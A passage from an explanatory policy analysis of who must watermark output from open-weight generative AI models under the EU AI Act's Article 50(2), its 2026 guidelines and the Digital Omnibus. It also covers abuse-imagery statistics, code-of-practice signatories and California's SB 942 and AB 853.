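The developer's task is the most realistic, since several methods already exist and the developer controls the training. Fine-tuners would have more trouble because they need a detector to tell whether a mark has survived, and only the developer can run one for some of the newer marks. Many fine-tuners are also hobbyists who release only weights, so a duty on them has no firmer basis in Article 50(2) than one on the original laboratory. The developer could help by providing a testing service and by training the mark to withstand merging, as Scharff and colleagues did.

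Hosting platforms are an attractive place to intervene because a few sites distribute a very large number of models. A platform could generate sample outputs from each upload and run the developer's detector on them. Adding a mark to someone else's model would be more intrusive, because the platform would have to alter the weights. It would also achieve little if the unmarked original was already public, since users could download that instead. The final code only encourages platforms that sign it to preserve metadata in the content they carry, and it has no measure on checking the models they host.

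### Abuse imagery from open models

WITNESS based its case on disinformation, but open image models also produce sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, reported on a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and found that 2,978 broke UK law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and generate images offline, with no chance of detection.

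*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made for producing deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the variants targeted women, and many were evidently meant for sexual images. Their makers often used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needed as few as 20 pictures of the victim and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

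Both publications predate the code, so neither takes a position on Measure 1.3. Piracy Monitor mentions disagreements between industry and civil society at the third round of workshops, but names no child-safety group. The figures are strong evidence that people abuse open models on a large scale, but they do not establish that a mark in the weights would reduce the abuse.

A mark would change little for offenders. It does not affect whether child sexual abuse imagery is illegal, and people who already hide on the dark web have good reason to look for an unmarked model. The variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted derive from Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux models, and copies of these are already in circulation. It is also uncertain whether a mark in a future image model would survive the LoRA training used to imitate a particular person, because the most detailed tests of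 LoRA concern text.

Investigators could benefit more, because they need to know whether a picture shows a real child who may still be in danger, and a reliable mark could help them set priorities. But a mark could not settle the question, because Article 50(2) covers manipulated as well as generated content, and an AI-edited photograph of real abuse could carry one too. An offender might also add a false mark to make a real photograph look synthetic. A missing mark would not show whether a picture was real. The final code requires signatories to give law enforcement free and unlimited access to their detectors, and to test whether someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. Police would still need detectors they could run themselves, since they could not simply upload illegal images to a company's website.

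Platforms could use marks to detect synthetic images at upload and send suspected sexual deepfakes for review. They would still have to judge what an image showed and whether the person in it had consented, because most synthetic images are harmless and a real intimate photograph can also be abusive. Sites that host the models can act earlier by removing a variant built to imitate a particular woman before more people download it.

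## Who has had to mark since August 2026

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. On 20 July 2026, the European Commission answered both disputed questions in guidelines. Under these guidelines, the provider of an open-source system must mark its output, as the Act already required. The developer of a model released without a system has no such duty, whatever the licence, although the Commission encourages marking anyway. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But under Article 99, member states must take the guidelines into account when they enforce the Act, so national authorities will probably start from them.

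### Where the Commission drew the line

Paragraph 24 of the guidelines exempts the providers of free and open-source components, including models, data and tools that others can build into a system, provided the components do not "constitute in themselves (in part or in whole) an AI system". Paragraph 27 places general-purpose and other generative models outside Article 50 and sets no licence condition, so a model with stricter licence terms is treated the same as a fully open-source one.

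A literal reading of "in part" would leave hardly any model exempt under paragraph 24, because any model is part of a system once someone builds one around it. The Commission presumably meant packages that bundle a working system with other material. Under the clearer wording of Recital 97 of the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

The paragraph on components was a late addition. The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), open for comment from 8 May to 3 June, only restated the rule for open-source systems. It encouraged developers of general-purpose models to add marks, mainly to help businesses that build on those models. The final version extends this encouragement to other generative models, such as a specialised voice generator, and to open-source components.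 It also adds a second reason, that marks in models help preserve trust in information. This is similar to WITNESS's argument for Measure 1.3, but it now supports only a recommendation.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a further reason to add marks. The Act requires them to reduce those risks, even if they publish only the weights, and the Commission says that model-level marking may be one of the measures, where appropriate. However, a developer could meet this duty with other measures, so it isn't a marking requirement.

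### Five cases

The table applies the guidelines to five common situations.

| Situation | Who must mark the output |
|---|---|
| A laboratory runs a public chatbot on its own open model | The laboratory |
| A laboratory publishes only weights | Nobody, until someone builds a system |
| A laboratory publishes weights with a ready-to-run interface | Probably the laboratory |
| A start-up sells an app built on someone else's weights | The start-up |
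| A person makes deepfakes at home with downloaded weights | The provider of the system, if the person downloaded a complete one; otherwise probably nobody |

A laboratory that offers a chatbot may build its mark into the model, or add it during inference or after generation. A watermark in the sampler is therefore acceptable, even though it does not come with the downloaded weights.

When a laboratory publishes only weights, the marking duty falls on whoever turns them into a system. That can include a company that builds a tool solely for its own staff, because under the guidelines an organisation is a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. A narrow exception covers strictly technical output that stays within the company, such as engineering designs.

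The start-up is a provider even if it trained nothing itself, a point the law firm Paul Weiss highlights for businesses that build applications on other companies' models. Both the guidelines and the final code let the start-up rely on an adequate mark already in the model. If it fine-tunes the model, it must check whether the mark has survived. If the weights never had a mark, it must add one, which is much easier when the app runs on the start-up's own servers than when customers download the whole program.

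### Weights with an interface

A laboratory that publishes weights with a ready-to-run interface is the hardest to classify. The guidelines give the example of a company whose application people can use directly, "without the need for modifications or additional components". A download that opens a window, accepts a prompt and returns a picture fits this description. The laboratory would have to ensure the pictures carry a mark, even though users generate them on their own computers.

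Many releases are less complete. A laboratory might publish weights with a ten-line script for running them, put a demonstration interface in a separate repository, or choose a file format that popular free programs can open immediately. The Commission's examples don't settle these cases. Laboratories could escape the duty by splitting one release in two if material in a separate repository didn't count. But treating weights with a short script as a system would extend the duty to a large share of open-weight releases, since developers often include sample code. A sensible test would be whether an ordinary user could generate content with only what the laboratory supplied. The Court of Justice might have to decide, for instance if a laboratory challenged a penalty and a national court referred the question.

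Even a laboratory that clearly provides a system might comply by using a mark that users can easily remove. The guidelines define robustness as covering "adversarial attacks", and a watermark in optional software offers little protection against them. But the Commission judges what is feasible within the system's "specific technical architecture and operational environment", and says the state of the art need not include research at an experimental stage. Many methods for marking weights come from recent research papers, so a laboratory could reasonably argue that the law does not yet require them.

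The Commission treats technical feasibility as objective, so small projects cannot argue that marking is technically infeasible because they lack resources, although the cost of implementation counts separately. Small projects also cannot normally rely on metadata alone, which the Commission accepts only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the vehicle.

The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. But the marking duty applies once people use the system or its output for other purposes, and a university that uploads an image generator for anyone to download can hardly prevent that.

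### Deepfakes made at home

The draft guidelines would have narrowed the exemption for purely personal use. In one example, someone who posted a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy would have had to label it. The Commission dropped this example from the final version. The stranger who posted the picture of the politician taking a bribe would probably have had to label it under the draft, but doesn't have to now.

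The picture probably needs a machine-readable mark only if the stranger downloaded a complete image generator. The personal-use exemption does not cover providers, but it would be a strained reading to say that someone who combines bare weights with a separate free program has assembled a system and so become its provider. A provider puts a system into service under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes someone running a program at home. The Commission's example of a provider that develops a system for its own use also mentions only organisations.

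### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. It gave providers of generative systems placed on the market before 2 August four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with Article 50(2). Systems released since 2 August have had to comply from the start. Content generated before that date needs no mark.

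The Omnibus requires these providers to take "the necessary steps". For an older open-source system, that can hardly mean more than updating the version in the public repository, since the provider cannot change copies already downloaded.

Lawmakers did not use the Omnibus to extend the open-source exemption to Article 50. They amended two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but left paragraph 12, which contains the exemption, unchanged.

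They also added a prohibition that binds open-source systems. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists "nudifier" apps among the targets. The ban covers systems intended for these purposes, as well as other systems if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

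The Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch warned in April, in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), that the ban could go too far for open-source AI. It argued that providers who took appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misused their systems. Recital 12 of the Omnibus meets much of this concern. Precautions must take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", which suggests that a provider need not prevent someone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Providers must respond to reported misuse with measures that are reasonable given how they released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example. Article 50(2) contains no such allowance.

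The ban may have the same gap as the marking duty, because it also applies to AI systems. Weights fine-tuned to imitate one woman might fall outside the ban if authorities interpret "AI system" in Article 5 as the Commission does in Article 50.

It is also unclear whether the ban on use covers people who make such images at home. Recital 12 describes the ban as applying to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The draft guidelines on Article 50 stated that criminal activity was not purely personal, but the final version omits this. Criminal law can still apply to these people even if the AI Act does not.

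### Signatories and practice

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code of practice by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. Anthropic signed the provider section, as did Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, which have all published open weights. Bria.ai, which develops image models, has also signed. The list of signatories does not include Stability AI, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, or the model-hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai.

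These signatures are weak evidence that future open-weight releases will be marked, because the code recommends but does not require marks in models. Black Forest Labs, for example, could mark every picture from its own online service and still publish the weights of its next Flux model without a mark.

Not signing the code is not evidence of a breach, because a company may comply in other ways. The Commission expects non-signatories to compare their measures with those in the code and explain any gaps, and warns that authorities may ask them for more information. Recital 41 of the Omnibus states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a signature does not prove compliance, although authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments.

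The clearest example of new practice is a closed model, Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reports that Anthropic uses an imperceptible watermark for text and signed metadata for images, and applies both worldwide. Anthropic controls the servers Claude runs on, so users cannot switch the watermark off.

Companies are also beginning to share watermarking technology. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners on SynthID, Google's watermark. Paul Weiss notes that signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that people can check content without trying each company's detector. This could lower the cost of detection for small open-source projects if they can use the shared tools.

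Article 50 applies to providers and deployers, so hosting a model file does not in itself create a duty. The Commission only encourages hosting services and platforms that spread AI-generated content to preserve the marks on it. However, a site may be providing a system if it offers a working generator on a model's page, as Hugging Face did with the five unmarked open models in the 2025 audit. In that case, the provider could be the site or the developer who uploaded the model, depending partly on whose name the generator carries.

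National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 in most cases, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that they may interpret it differently. The Commission's AI Office enforces it where one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and the Omnibus extended this to companies in the same group. The laboratory's chatbot would therefore normally come under the AI Office, and the start-up's app under a national authority. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain to the authorities. No penalty for unmarked output from an open-weight system was publicly known by 5 December 2026, three days after the deadline for existing systems.

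### California's duties on licensees and hosting sites

California has placed duties on two groups that Article 50 leaves out. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not text. If such a provider licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the disclosure function. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

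AB 853, an amending law of October 2025, postponed the start of these duties to 2 August 2026 and added a rule for sites that offer a generative system's source code or weights for download. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required disclosures. California's rule therefore binds the site from which the stranger would download the model, whereas the EU relies on encouragement there. The rule's effect will depend on what sites know, and a site that never tests its models could claim it did not know they lacked the disclosures. The duty to revoke licences is also hard to apply to open-source releases, because many open-source licences do not let the developer withdraw permission from someone who has kept to their terms.
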